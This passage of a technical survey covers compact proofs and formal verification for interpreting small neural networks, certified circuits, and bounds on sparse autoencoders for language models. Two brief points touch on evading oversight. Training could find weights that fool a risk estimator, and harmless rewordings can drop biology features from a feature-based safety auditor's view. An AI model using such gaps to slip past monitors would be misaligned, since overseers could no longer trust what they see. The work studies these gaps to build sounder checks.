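|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Together, the last two patterns mean that one half always computes the opposite of the other, because "not (a and b)" is the same as "(not a) or (not b)". A statement or its opposite is always true, so nothing remains to be explained.

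In this example, the best explanation is also a proof, and it needs 23 observations instead of 256 tests. That won't always be possible. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would expect no explanation to do better than treating its output as random. ARC also uses the total to judge when to stop looking for a better explanation, since there is no reason to expect one if the total matches the amount of selection that produced the behaviour.

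### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* applied these ideas to very small networks trained on algorithmic tasks. The main examples are recurrent networks that read a list of real numbers and report the position of the second largest. ARC tries to calculate each network's accuracy from its weights, and compares the result with a random-sampling estimate that uses the same amount of computation. Sampling is a demanding standard because, for a network that is right about 95% of the time, 10,000 samples usually give its accuracy to within a few tenths of a percentage point.

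The smallest of the three networks has 10 weights and reads two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. The difference between its two output scores is made of linear pieces. On each piece the difference has the form

a × (first number) − b × (second number),

where a and b are positive. On four of the pieces, knowing which of a and b is larger is enough to show that the network is always right. On the other two, a and b are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost the same. This gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to do as well. The explanation costs about 40 bits, and ARC considers the network fully understood.

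The analysis also leads to an exact program. If all the weights are +1 or −1, with suitable signs, the network's two stored values after reading x and then y are

ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y).

The hand-built network's output scores are y − x for the first position and x − y for the second. This proves that, in exact arithmetic, the position of the smaller number gets the higher score whenever the two numbers differ. The trained network needs its own calculation because its weights only approximate those of the hand-built network.

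The next network has 32 weights, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries in the network's weights to reduce the number of cases, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC believes it more or less understands this network, but is less sure.

The third network has 432 weights, takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3% accurate. ARC recovered only part of its mechanism. One of the 16 stored values is approximately the largest number before the latest one, and another is approximately the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. A few others hold the maximum of all but one of the numbers so far. ARC used features like these to build a larger network by hand, which is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other values have denser connections, and ARC has not worked out how the approximation errors combine. ARC had no accuracy estimate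 competitive with sampling, and offered the problem as an open challenge.

This recurrent network has about a twentieth as many weights as the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers, for which Gross and colleagues proved a lower bound of 95.3% on accuracy. The goals differ, since a lower bound can be useful when it is several points below the true accuracy. Even so, the number of weights is as poor a guide to the difficulty of verification here as it was in VNN-COMP. A single attention layer with one dominant pattern is easier to verify than a recurrent network that applies a ReLU to 16 interacting values ten times.

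### Random networks, where the assumption holds

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies feed-forward networks with independent random weights. Its method uses a network's weights to estimate the average output over random inputs, without running the network on any of them.

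The method follows the distribution of values through the network. It starts with the mean and correlations of the inputs, then computes the same quantities after each layer. For example, if a value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average after a ReLU is about 0.40. More detailed versions also track how far the values depart from a normal distribution.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions had a squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling with the same number of operations. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that their best method needs fewer operations than sampling to reach a given error, if the number of layers is fixed, the network is wide enough, and the error is small enough. The proof is for networks that use polynomial functions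 instead of ReLUs.

The advantage was greatest for rare events. The same amount of computation allowed only 5,695 random samples, which would usually miss an event that happens once in 500,000 inputs. The new method estimated probabilities of about that size with a typical error below 30%.

The theorem limits the average error over random choices of weights, so it gives no guarantee for any one network. It also assumes that the weights are unrelated, as they are by construction in these networks. Training creates relationships between weights, and Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem. They suggest treating the weights as a structured part plus a random part, and expect that finding the structure will require a record of how training produced it. The same applies to weights that an adversary has chosen. Winer describes a plan to use such estimates during training to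 make catastrophic behaviour less likely. This requires an estimator that is robust to adversaries, because training could otherwise lower the estimated risk by finding weights for which the estimate is wrong.

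## Networks that learn modular addition and group multiplication

There is an obvious discrete program for finding a maximum, and the network that Gross and colleagues studied roughly follows it. On some other discrete tasks, networks learn mechanisms built from angles and waves, which look nothing like the code a person would write. Addition modulo p and combining permutations are two well-studied examples, and they help show whether a proof needs discrete internal values or only some structure it can use.

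### Adding on a circle

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12, as on a clock face. Networks trained on this task tend to arrange the numbers 0 to p − 1 around a circle, which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes as a robust regularity across many studies. The number n sits at the angle 2πkn/p, where the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. The score for a candidate answer c is then roughly

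cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With p = 5 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart. To add 3 and 4, the network combines their angles, 216° and 288°. The total is 504°, or one full turn plus 144°, which is the position of 2.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The right answer leads by 0.69.

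Researchers have described two ways of combining the angles, the "clock" and the "pizza". According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), a clock circuit computes the sum of the angles, which requires multiplying parts of the two inputs together. A pizza circuit only has to add the two points as vectors. For example, the midpoint of 3 and 4 lies at 252°, and doubling that angle gives 504° again.

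In the pizza method, the signal nearly vanishes when two numbers lie on almost opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre. The signal's strength is |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|. With p = 59 and k = 1, two numbers that are 29 apart produce only 2.7% of the full signal. With k = 2, the same two numbers produce 99.9%, so a network that uses several frequencies can get a strong signal from one when the signal from another is weak.

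Using several frequencies also widens the margin between the right answer's score and that of the best wrong answer. With p = 59, any single frequency gives a margin of less than 0.006. One closely studied network uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. If all four counted equally and were at full strength, the right answer would score 4 and the best wrong answer 1.89.

Rounding these cosines to 0 or 1 would destroy most of their information, so a proof can't treat them as noisy bits, as it could with the carry in a recurrent adder.

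### A layer that approximates an integral

The pizza method requires doubling an angle, and the feed-forward layer, with its ReLUs, is the only part of these networks that could do this. Earlier researchers had confirmed that it does by running the network on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how the layer doubles the angle in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. They studied one-layer transformers with p = 59 and 512 neurons, and fixed the attention weights so that attention only adds the two inputs. They continued training until the networks were right on all 3,481 input pairs.

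In the network studied most closely, nearly every neuron responds mainly to one frequency, and each has its own angle φ. If s is the angle of the midpoint and t is the angle of a candidate answer, the neuron computes ReLU(cos(s + φ)), multiplies it by cos(t + 2φ), and adds the product to the candidate's score. The factor of 2 comes from the weights, in which each neuron's output angle is almost exactly twice its input angle.

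The neurons' angles are spread around the whole circle, so the sum over neurons resembles an integral over all angles:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2s − t), with φ running from −π to π.

Since 2s is the angle of a + b, the right-hand side is the score the network needs.

Adding up the areas of thin rectangles under a curve approximates its integral. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The neuron's angle determines the rectangle's height, and the size of the neuron's weights determines the width. When s and t are both 0, the exact integral is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons would give 0.785, and sixteen would give 0.693. The trained network averages 128 neurons per frequency.

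### How tight the bound is

To bound the error, Yip and colleagues write ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part integrates to zero, so they concentrate on the |x| part, whose curve has a slope no steeper than 2. At a distance r from the point where a neuron samples the curve, the rectangle's height is therefore off by at most 2r. For a rectangle of width w centred on that point, the error in the area is at most w²/2.

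Adding up these errors gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c at once. Frequency 12 has about 116 neurons, judging by the average gap between their angles. If they were evenly spaced, the bound would be about 0.17, or a fifth of the integral's average size of 0.85. The real neurons are unevenly spaced, and their output angles aren't exactly double their input angles, so the bounds are looser. The table gives the errors as a share of the integral's average size:

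| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error of the sum | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proved bound | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

The formula printed for this step swaps the case where a neuron's angle lies inside its rectangle with the case where it lies outside. The bounds are valid only if the researchers' code handles the two cases correctly.

Once the angles and widths are known, computing the bound takes one pass through the neurons. Running the network on every pair of inputs takes about 1.8 million neuron evaluations, 512 for each of the 3,481 pairs. The saving in computation grows with p, because the number of pairs grows as p².

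Yip and colleagues call a bound non-vacuous if it is below 100%, meaning it beats assuming the integral is zero. This standard is much weaker than proving an answer correct. Suppose again that the four frequencies count equally, each giving the right answer one point at full strength. The four bounds together then allow an error of about 1.4 in any score, so the margin lemma would require a lead of 2.8. The lead is only 2.1 even when a = b, which puts every frequency at full strength. The actual errors of the sums add up to about 0.1, which would be small enough.

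The bound also leaves out parts of the network, including the x/2 part of each ReLU, the biases and the paths that bypass the feed-forward layer. Yip and colleagues list a complete bound as future work. Their proof shows something about how the layer works, but they know the network's accuracy only from running it on every pair.

The mechanism is common but not universal. In 100 of 151 networks trained from different random seeds, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. These 100 networks had 358 frequencies in total. For 82% of those, the actual errors were all below 0.1, and the median bound was 0.40, about half the trivial bound of 0.85.

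The pizza formula is incomplete. It explains 86% of the variation in the main network's scores, while the clock formula explains 98%, even though this network's fixed attention can't multiply its inputs. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second, weaker response that most neurons have at twice their main frequency. This response helps the right answer most when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, where the pizza signal fails.

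### Permutations as shuffled corners

The numbers 0 to p − 1 form a group under addition modulo p. In a group, any two elements combine to give an element of the group, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The six ways of rearranging three objects also form a group, called S3. Order matters in S3, because swapping two objects and then rotating all three can give a different result from rotating first and then swapping.

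A permutation representation describes each element of a group as a rearrangement of a fixed set of points. For S3, the points can be the corners of an equilateral triangle. Two elements rotate the triangle, three reflect it and one leaves it unchanged. Similarly, S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects, rearranges five points in four-dimensional space that are all the same distance apart.

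Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found sets of points like these in the weights of trained networks. The paper first appeared in October 2024 as *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. Their main networks have one hidden layer of 128 neurons and must compute the product xy of two elements x and y of S5.

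For a candidate answer z, let g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, the shuffle that remains after undoing x on one side of z and y on the other. This shuffle leaves everything in place exactly when z is the right answer. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of points. It subtracts a number that depends on y from one that depends on x, then applies a ReLU. With a neuron for every pair, the total score depends only on g, even though the network never computes g explicitly.

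The triangle shows why the right answer wins. The network has also learned a direction, and each corner has a height along it. Suppose the heights are 1, 0 and −1. Apart from an overall scale, the formula that Wu and colleagues recovered then gives each candidate a score of

2 − 1.5 × (total distance that g moves corners upwards).

| What g does | Upward movement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (right answer) | 0 | 2 |
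| Swaps the top and middle corners | 1 | 0.5 |
| Swaps the middle and bottom corners | 1 | 0.5 |
| Swaps the top and bottom corners | 2 | −1 |
| Rotates the triangle, in either direction | 2 | −1 |

If all the heights differ, any shuffle that moves a corner must move at least one corner up, so every wrong answer scores lower than the right one. The exact heights don't matter, and the same reasoning works for the five points of S5. The mechanism is partly discrete, because the points form a finite set, and partly continuous, because the direction can be anything. The proof relies on the points being shuffled among themselves and on every neuron using the same direction.

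### Rival explanations as verifiers

Two earlier teams had studied the same kind of network and disagreed about how it works. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that the network turns each permutation into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that it works by elimination. In their account, a neuron might be inactive only when the product sends object 2 to position 5. When it is active, it favours all the permutations that don't. A set such as "all permutations that send 2 to 5" is called a coset.

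Wu and colleagues compared explanations by building them into verifiers. Their verifier for the shuffled-points explanation takes the network's weights and a label for each neuron, then does the following:

1. It builds an idealised network that fits the explanation exactly.
2. It computes how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. It uses the differences between the two sets of weights to bound how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
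4. It counts the input pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible error.

This is the two-step argument with the idealised network as P, and it closes the equivalence gap for every pair included in the count. Wrong labels can't inflate the result, because they only make the idealised network differ more from the real one. Like the proofs for the maximum, the argument does not account for floating-point error.

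The symmetry makes the second step very quick. The idealised network's scores depend only on g, so its lead is the same for all 14,400 pairs and only one pair needs to be run. The third step takes most of the time. The number of operations it needs grows with the square of the group's size, whereas the number needed to run every pair grows with the cube.

The researchers trained 100 networks on S5. Running every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and gave a mean accuracy of 100%. The shuffled-points verifier took 0.75 seconds and proved a lower bound on accuracy that averaged 50.4%. The bound was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest, and it was at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The times exclude finding the labels, which relied on a fragile clustering step that the researchers ran several times for each network, keeping the best result.

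The coset verifier proved a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. It has to use worst-case values for everything the coset explanation leaves unspecified, such as the size of each neuron's activation when it is nonzero. In the idealised coset networks, the correct answer scored higher than the others, but the possible error was much larger than that margin.

Stander and colleagues supported their account with experiments that altered the network and measured the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group lacks the kind of cosets the explanation needs, yet the results were similar. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0% in both cases, and reversing both signs left it near 100%. So these experiments couldn't distinguish a network that uses cosets from one that doesn't, whereas the verifiers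 gave very different results for the two explanations.

### What a failed bound means

A bound of 0% can occur because the explanation does not fit the network, or because the proof technique is too crude to show that it fits. The group networks provide evidence of both.

When the shuffled-points verifier failed, Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that many actually departed from the explanation. In some, the learned direction varied between neurons, and in others, neurons were missing for some pairs of points. One or both problems affected 45 of the 100 networks. The mean bound among the other 55 was 91.7%, which is enough to account for the whole 50.4% average across all 100. The failed proofs thus led the researchers to networks they didn't understand. By contrast, Gross and colleagues reported that their proofs for the maximum hadn't produced qualitatively new insights.

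These 45 networks still answer correctly, by some mechanism the explanation doesn't capture. The explanation failed more often for other groups, including 48% of networks trained on S4 (the rearrangements of four objects) and 78% of those trained on A5 (a group made up of half the elements of S5).

The coset result is harder to interpret. The neurons in all the S5 networks respond to cosets, as the shuffled-points explanation implies they should, so the coset explanation is incomplete rather than false. Wu and colleagues also concede that their verifier for the coset explanation may make unnecessarily harsh assumptions. They conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but that a poor or vacuous bound is not strong evidence against it.

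For modular addition, the proof technique is clearly weak. The sum over neurons is close to the integral, with actual errors of 3% to 5%, but the proved error bounds are 11 to 16 times larger. One reason is that the errors partly cancel when neurons crowd together in one part of the circle and thin out next to it, and Yip and colleagues don't have an efficient way to account for this cancellation in their bounds.

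In a network this small, one can tell the two causes apart by running both the real and the idealised network on every input. If their scores differ by more than the margin allows, the explanation is incomplete. If the scores are close but the bound is large, the problem is the technique. This test can't be used on networks with too many inputs to run.

How well the method works also depends on what is being proved. Wu and colleagues tried to adapt it to bound the networks' loss, which reflects how confident the answers are as well as whether they are correct. They couldn't get meaningful bounds, even for networks whose accuracy they had proved to be near 100%.

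### Proofs as a measure of explanations

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on the philosophy of science to examine what makes one explanation of a network better than another. They compare four approaches and judge one of them, compact proofs, promising because it directly measures both accuracy, by the tightness of the bound, and simplicity, by the computation the proof requires. A good explanation improves one without making the other worse. This assessment is not independent, since Jaburi also co-wrote the paper on group networks.

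On S5, the saving in computation was modest. The contrast between the two explanations, whose verifiers had similar running-time limits, is more informative.

Compact proofs can only be used to test an explanation that someone has already found. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models. They cite *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation*, a paper by Jaburi, Mehta and colleagues listed as forthcoming in 2025, which doesn't seem to have been published. Its title suggests training a network further until it fits its explanation, which should reduce the error that a verifier has to allow for. As with rounding, the proof would then apply to the fine-tuned network rather than the original.

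### Newer accounts of modular addition

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of the same algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders modulo 7 and 13 uniquely identify a whole number from 0 to 90. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number is 10.

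The networks use a looser version. Each neuron fires for a set of numbers that lie close together on its own circle, and that set includes the right answer. Neurons with other frequencies fire for different sets, and the right answer is the number the sets have in common. This works even when p is prime, and so has no factors to take remainders by.

McCracken and colleagues also prove how many frequencies this takes. Choose m frequencies at random and add up their cosines with equal weight. For a modulus n, the right answer leads every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

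m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, four frequencies are enough for n = 59 and nine for n = 59,000. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of n.

The theorem assumes that every neuron follows an exact cosine with a single frequency, so it describes an idealised network. A proof about a trained network would still need a bound on the difference between the two. That bound may be harder to get with the more general account, which covers more networks because it leaves out details such as how the angles combine. Omissions of this kind made the coset bounds vacuous.

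Proofs designed for these small networks may also not apply to a language model that does similar arithmetic. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama handles cyclic quantities such as hours of the day with ordinary base-10 addition. When it calculates the time four hours after 18:00, the neurons that respond strongly do so with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. A proof that assumes a single 24-hour circle would therefore describe the wrong mechanism.

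So far, people have had to design each proof in this line of work by hand for one kind of network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to scaling the proofs. The paper outlines a general procedure that starts from features another program has learned to detect inside a network. In tests on a small language model that writes children's stories, the procedure gave non-vacuous bounds for individual feed-forward layers but not for the whole model.

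## Certifying circuits and sparse feature models in larger networks

For most larger networks, nobody has a complete program to verify. Researchers may have a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components that seems to produce some behaviour, or a simpler network that imitates one layer. A verifier can still bound how much such a partial description differs from the network on a stated set of inputs. Two papers from 2026 do this, one for circuits in image networks and the other for simpler networks that imitate layers in language models.

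### Joining a network to its circuit

Researchers usually test a circuit by patching, which means holding every other component at a fixed value, such as zero or its average, and checking that the output hardly changes.

A circuit that matches a network on a few inputs can still differ from it on others. Suppose a network computes 3 ReLU(x) + 0.2 ReLU(x − 0.5), and the circuit keeps only the first neuron. At x = 0.4 the second neuron is inactive, so the two outputs match. At x = 1 the network gives 3.1 and the circuit gives 3. This difference of 0.1 is the largest for any x between 0 and 1.

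Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtain bounds like this from an ordinary verifier, α,β-CROWN. They build a combined network that feeds the same input to the full network and a copy of the circuit, then outputs the scores of both. The specification requires the scores to differ by at most a tolerance δ for every input in a region. If the verifier proves this, the circuit is input-robust. The circuit in the example is input-robust for x between 0 and 1 with δ = 0.1.

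Patching raises a separate problem, because a component may never be zero on real inputs. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, patching robustness. The circuit's input stays fixed, while the components outside the circuit take any values they could take together on inputs from a region. With x fixed at 0.4 and a region from 0 to 1, the second neuron in the example can take any value from 0 to 0.5. The circuit's output then lies between 1.2 and 1.3, and the network's is 1.2, so δ = 0.1 is again enough.

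Patching robustness becomes trivial as the region shrinks. If the region contains only the fixed input, the patched components keep their real values and every circuit passes, even one with no components. The search once returned an empty circuit in an experiment that combined both guarantees, which Hadad and colleagues left out of their results.

### What the certified circuits cover

The search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. The ordinary version keeps a removal if the scores still match on sampled images. The certified version keeps a removal only if the verifier proves the bound, with a limit of 45 seconds per query. Each circuit covers three test images from the same class and small changes to them, so the guarantees are local.

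The networks are small. One has 34 neurons, each counted as a component, and recognises MNIST digits with 95.2% accuracy. The others are convolutional, and their components are filters, each applying one set of weights across the image. These networks classify CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs or, in TaxiNet, predict a control value for a taxiing aircraft from a picture of the runway.

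The table gives the results for input robustness. Sizes are averages, with the sampling-based circuit first and the certified one second.

| Network | Components | Permitted change per input value | δ | Sampling-based circuits that passed | Circuit size | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 2 | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 2 | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 50 minutes |
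| Traffic signs | 48 | 0.001 | 5 | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits all pass by construction. They are only slightly larger than the circuits found by the sampling-based search, but that search was faster, taking a third of a second or less. The percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

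Larger regions are harder to cover with a small circuit. On MNIST, 46% of the sampling-based circuits passed when each input value could change by 0.005, and none passed at 0.05. The certified circuits at 0.05 kept an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons. Some of those neurons may remain only because a query timed out, since the search keeps any component whose removal it can't certify.

For patching robustness, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or average values passed. The certified circuits for CIFAR-10 took 90 minutes each and kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, so they were only slightly simpler than the full network. On MNIST, the certified circuits had 17.0 neurons, compared with 19.2 for uncertified circuits found with average values and 20.0 for those found with zeros. They were probably smaller because values from a nearby image disturb the network less than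 zeros do.

In the main experiments on classifiers, the tolerance applies only to the score of the right class, so a circuit can meet it and still output another class if that class's score rises enough. On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues also tried requiring all ten scores to stay within 4 of the network's. The certified circuits then averaged 28.1 neurons, and the margin lemma guarantees the same answer only where the network's top score leads by more than 8. They also tried requiring the right class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, which gave circuits averaging 12.0 neurons. This requirement is closer to what a proof about answers needs, but it checks only one rival class.

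Certifying a circuit does not reduce the computation needed to verify the network itself. Every query contains the full network as well as the circuit, so checking only the network's answers over the same region would be a smaller problem. The extra computation provides assurance that the explanation holds throughout the region.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

A smaller circuit is usually easier to understand, but "as small as possible" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate them with a toy network that has two input bits, x1 and x2, and six components:

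- v1 outputs x2.
- v2 and v3 both output x1.
- v4 and v5 both output x1 ^ x2, where ^ means "exclusive or".
- v6 always outputs 0.

The network combines all six with ^. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always x2. Removing a component means setting it to 0. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs x2 on all four possible inputs.

| Kind of minimality | Condition on a faithful circuit | Example |
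|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v1 |

The circuit with v1, v2 and v3 shows why testing components one at a time isn't enough. Removing v2 alone or v3 alone changes the answer, but removing both does not. (For the weakest kind, the paper uses v1 to v5 as its example. Removing any one of those five changes the answer, so that circuit is in fact locally minimal.)

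The toy network also shows that a faithful circuit may not be the only explanation. One circuit copies x2, while the circuit with v2 and v4 computes x2 from x1 and x1 ^ x2. Both are exact on every input and neither contains a smaller faithful circuit, so a proof of faithfulness gives no reason to prefer one as the network's real mechanism.

Stronger kinds of minimality take more queries. For 34 neurons, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about six queries. Repeated passes find a locally minimal circuit but may need up to 595 queries. A single pass of 34 queries is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The toy network doesn't meet this condition, since v1 is faithful alone but not together with v2.

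Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds for circuits with both robustness guarantees if the patching region contains the input region and any mixture of reachable internal values is also reachable. The second requirement is strict and fails, for example, when one neuron computes ReLU(x) and another computes ReLU(−x). Each can be positive, but not both at once, so some mixtures of their reachable values are unreachable.

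Under the same condition, one can prove that no smaller circuit exists. If removing neurons 3 and 7 together breaks the full network, every faithful circuit must contain at least one of them. Enough such facts give a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues computed these limits for 50 MNIST images by testing groups of up to three neurons, which took thousands of queries per image. Some circuits from the single-pass search matched the limit.

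### Stand-ins for parts of a language model

Circuits made of ordinary neurons are less useful in language models, because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to stand in for part of the model. A sparse autoencoder converts the list of numbers that the model keeps at one position into a much longer list of features, and is trained to rebuild the original list from them. A transcoder has the same design, but is trained to reproduce the output of a feed-forward layer from that layer's input.

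Training pushes most of a sparse autoencoder's features to zero on any given input. In GPT-2, one such autoencoder turns 768 numbers into 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active on a typical input. Another language model reads the texts that activate each feature and writes a label for it, so a person can read the active features as a short list of concepts.

Ladner and Althoff give an example of how this can go wrong. A user asks Google's Gemma 2 2B how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment bought online. At the word "culture", four of the eight strongest features have biological labels, which might lead a safety auditor to refuse the request. The researchers searched the region spanned by the internal values that harmless rewordings produce, such as "somebody" for "someone". They found a point where all four biological features had dropped out of the top eight.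 However, there may be no sentence that produces the internal values at that point.

They ran similar searches on five language models. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, allowing one word to be replaced with a synonym reduced the overlap between the original top 20 features and the new top 20 to 0.37 on average across layers. Overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists, so 0.37 means about 11 shared features. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the average fell to 0.13, or between four and five shared features.

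### Bounding the stand-in's error

A search can find a bad case but can't rule out a worse one. To get a guarantee, Ladner and Althoff subtract the transcoder's output from the feed-forward layer's output and treat the result as a single network. For a sparse autoencoder, they subtract its output from its input. A verifier then looks for the smallest upper bound δ that it can prove for every entry of the difference, while attacks give a lower bound on the true worst case.

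The thousands of features would normally make this slow, but each stand-in has only one nonlinear layer, between two linear ones. Once the verifier has replaced the nonlinear layer with linear bounds, it can multiply the three steps into one 768-by-768 matrix. For GPT-2, this cuts the time and memory for the stand-in by a factor of about 32. Verification took a median of 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. Ladner and Althoff also proved in Lean that the steps they added to the verifier are sound.

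The bound applies to a box of internal values. To build the box, the researchers took sentences from Wikipedia articles, reworded each one in several ways, and recorded the model's values at one ambiguous word. The box runs from the lowest to the highest recorded value of each entry. If two versions of a sentence give (1.0, 4.0) and (1.4, 3.5), the box covers 1.0 to 1.4 for the first entry and 3.5 to 4.0 for the second. It therefore includes (1.4, 4.0), which neither version produced, but excludes (1.5, 3.8), which a third version might produce.

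For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified error was below 1 on average, which is similar to how much rewording a sentence changes the model's own values. The error grew in later layers, until Ladner and Althoff doubt that the features allow meaningful interpretation. Loose bounds can't explain the whole increase, because the errors that the attacks found also grew. Transcoders generally had larger errors than sparse autoencoders, which only have to copy their input.

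The researchers then retrained the stand-ins for verification. Ordinary training reduces the error at individual points. This method also passes a whole box of inputs through the stand-in and penalises the size of the resulting set of errors. At layer 6 of GPT-2, it reduced the sparse autoencoder's median certified error by about 90% and the number of features active on an unaltered sentence from 74 to 14.

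That still left a median bound of about 50, and the bound was above 870 for a quarter of the test sentences. By comparison, the entries in the median sentence's box vary by at most 0.69 in either direction. So the bound permits errors far larger than the variation the stand-in is supposed to track, though the true worst-case error may be smaller.

Retraining also has a drawback when the changes are small. The next table gives the median certified error at layer 6 when every entry can change by the same amount. Each row uses a separately retrained autoencoder.

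| Permitted change | Original autoencoder | Retrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

For the smallest change, retraining nearly tripled the error. For the largest, both bounds are too loose to be useful.

### Features near their thresholds

Even a perfect stand-in can give an unstable list of active features. Suppose a model stores one number, x, and a sparse autoencoder describes it with two features:

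biology = ReLU(x − 1)

workplace = ReLU(1 − x)

It rebuilds x as 1 + biology − workplace, which is exactly right for every x. The certified error is 0.

| x | Biology | Workplace | Active feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 0 | Biology |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | Workplace |
| 3.00 | 2.00 | 0 | Biology |

A small change in x, from 1.01 to 0.99, reverses the interpretation. At x = 3, the biology feature stays active unless x falls by at least 2. Calling a feature "active" therefore leaves out its distance from the threshold, which plays the same role as the margin does for an answer. These features can take values close to the threshold, unlike bits stored near 0 or 1, so a proof can't treat them as noisy bits.

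In GPT-2's sparse autoencoder at layer 6, about 74 features were active on an unaltered sentence, but about 8,400 could be active somewhere in that sentence's box. They need not all be active at once, just as the biology and workplace features are never active together. Retraining reduced the number that could be active to about 5,600.

Reading only the 20 strongest features doesn't solve the problem. Ladner and Althoff count a feature as certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can ever reach its lowest possible value. After retraining, only two or three of the original top 20 passed this test. The test is conservative, because a feature's lowest value and the other features' highest values may not occur at the same point. Some of the instability also comes from the model itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym rewordings.

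With ReLU, a feature that has just become active has almost no effect on the output. Some other designs switch features on abruptly. The sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models use JumpReLU, which outputs 0 up to a threshold and the input unchanged above it. If the threshold is 2, an increase from 1.99 to 2.01 changes the output from 0 to 2.01. When the input could fall on either side of the threshold, the verifier has to allow for both outcomes, which loosens its bounds.

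The sparse autoencoder for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B keeps only the 32 largest of its 131,072 features, so a feature can switch off because another one grew. At layer 1, single-synonym changes left about 5,300 features that the verifier couldn't classify as always kept or never kept. When a language model rephrased the sentence, that number rose to 131,037, nearly all of them. The verifier could still bound the reconstruction error, at a median of 1.9, because it uses the fact that exactly 32 features are kept, even when it can't determine which.

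### Why the layers don't yet add up to a model

Ladner and Althoff certify each layer separately because verifiers can't yet propagate a set of sentences through a whole language model precisely enough to be useful. Each certificate covers only the box of sampled values at that layer, not every harmless rewording of the sentence.

They propose to connect the layers by having the verifier show that each block sends everything in its box into the next block's box. The first box would hold every permitted version of the input sentence. If this worked for every block, and each stand-in had a small certified error on its box, the guarantees would cover the whole model. The 16 checks for the recurrent adder use the same kind of argument, where each region has to lead into the next.

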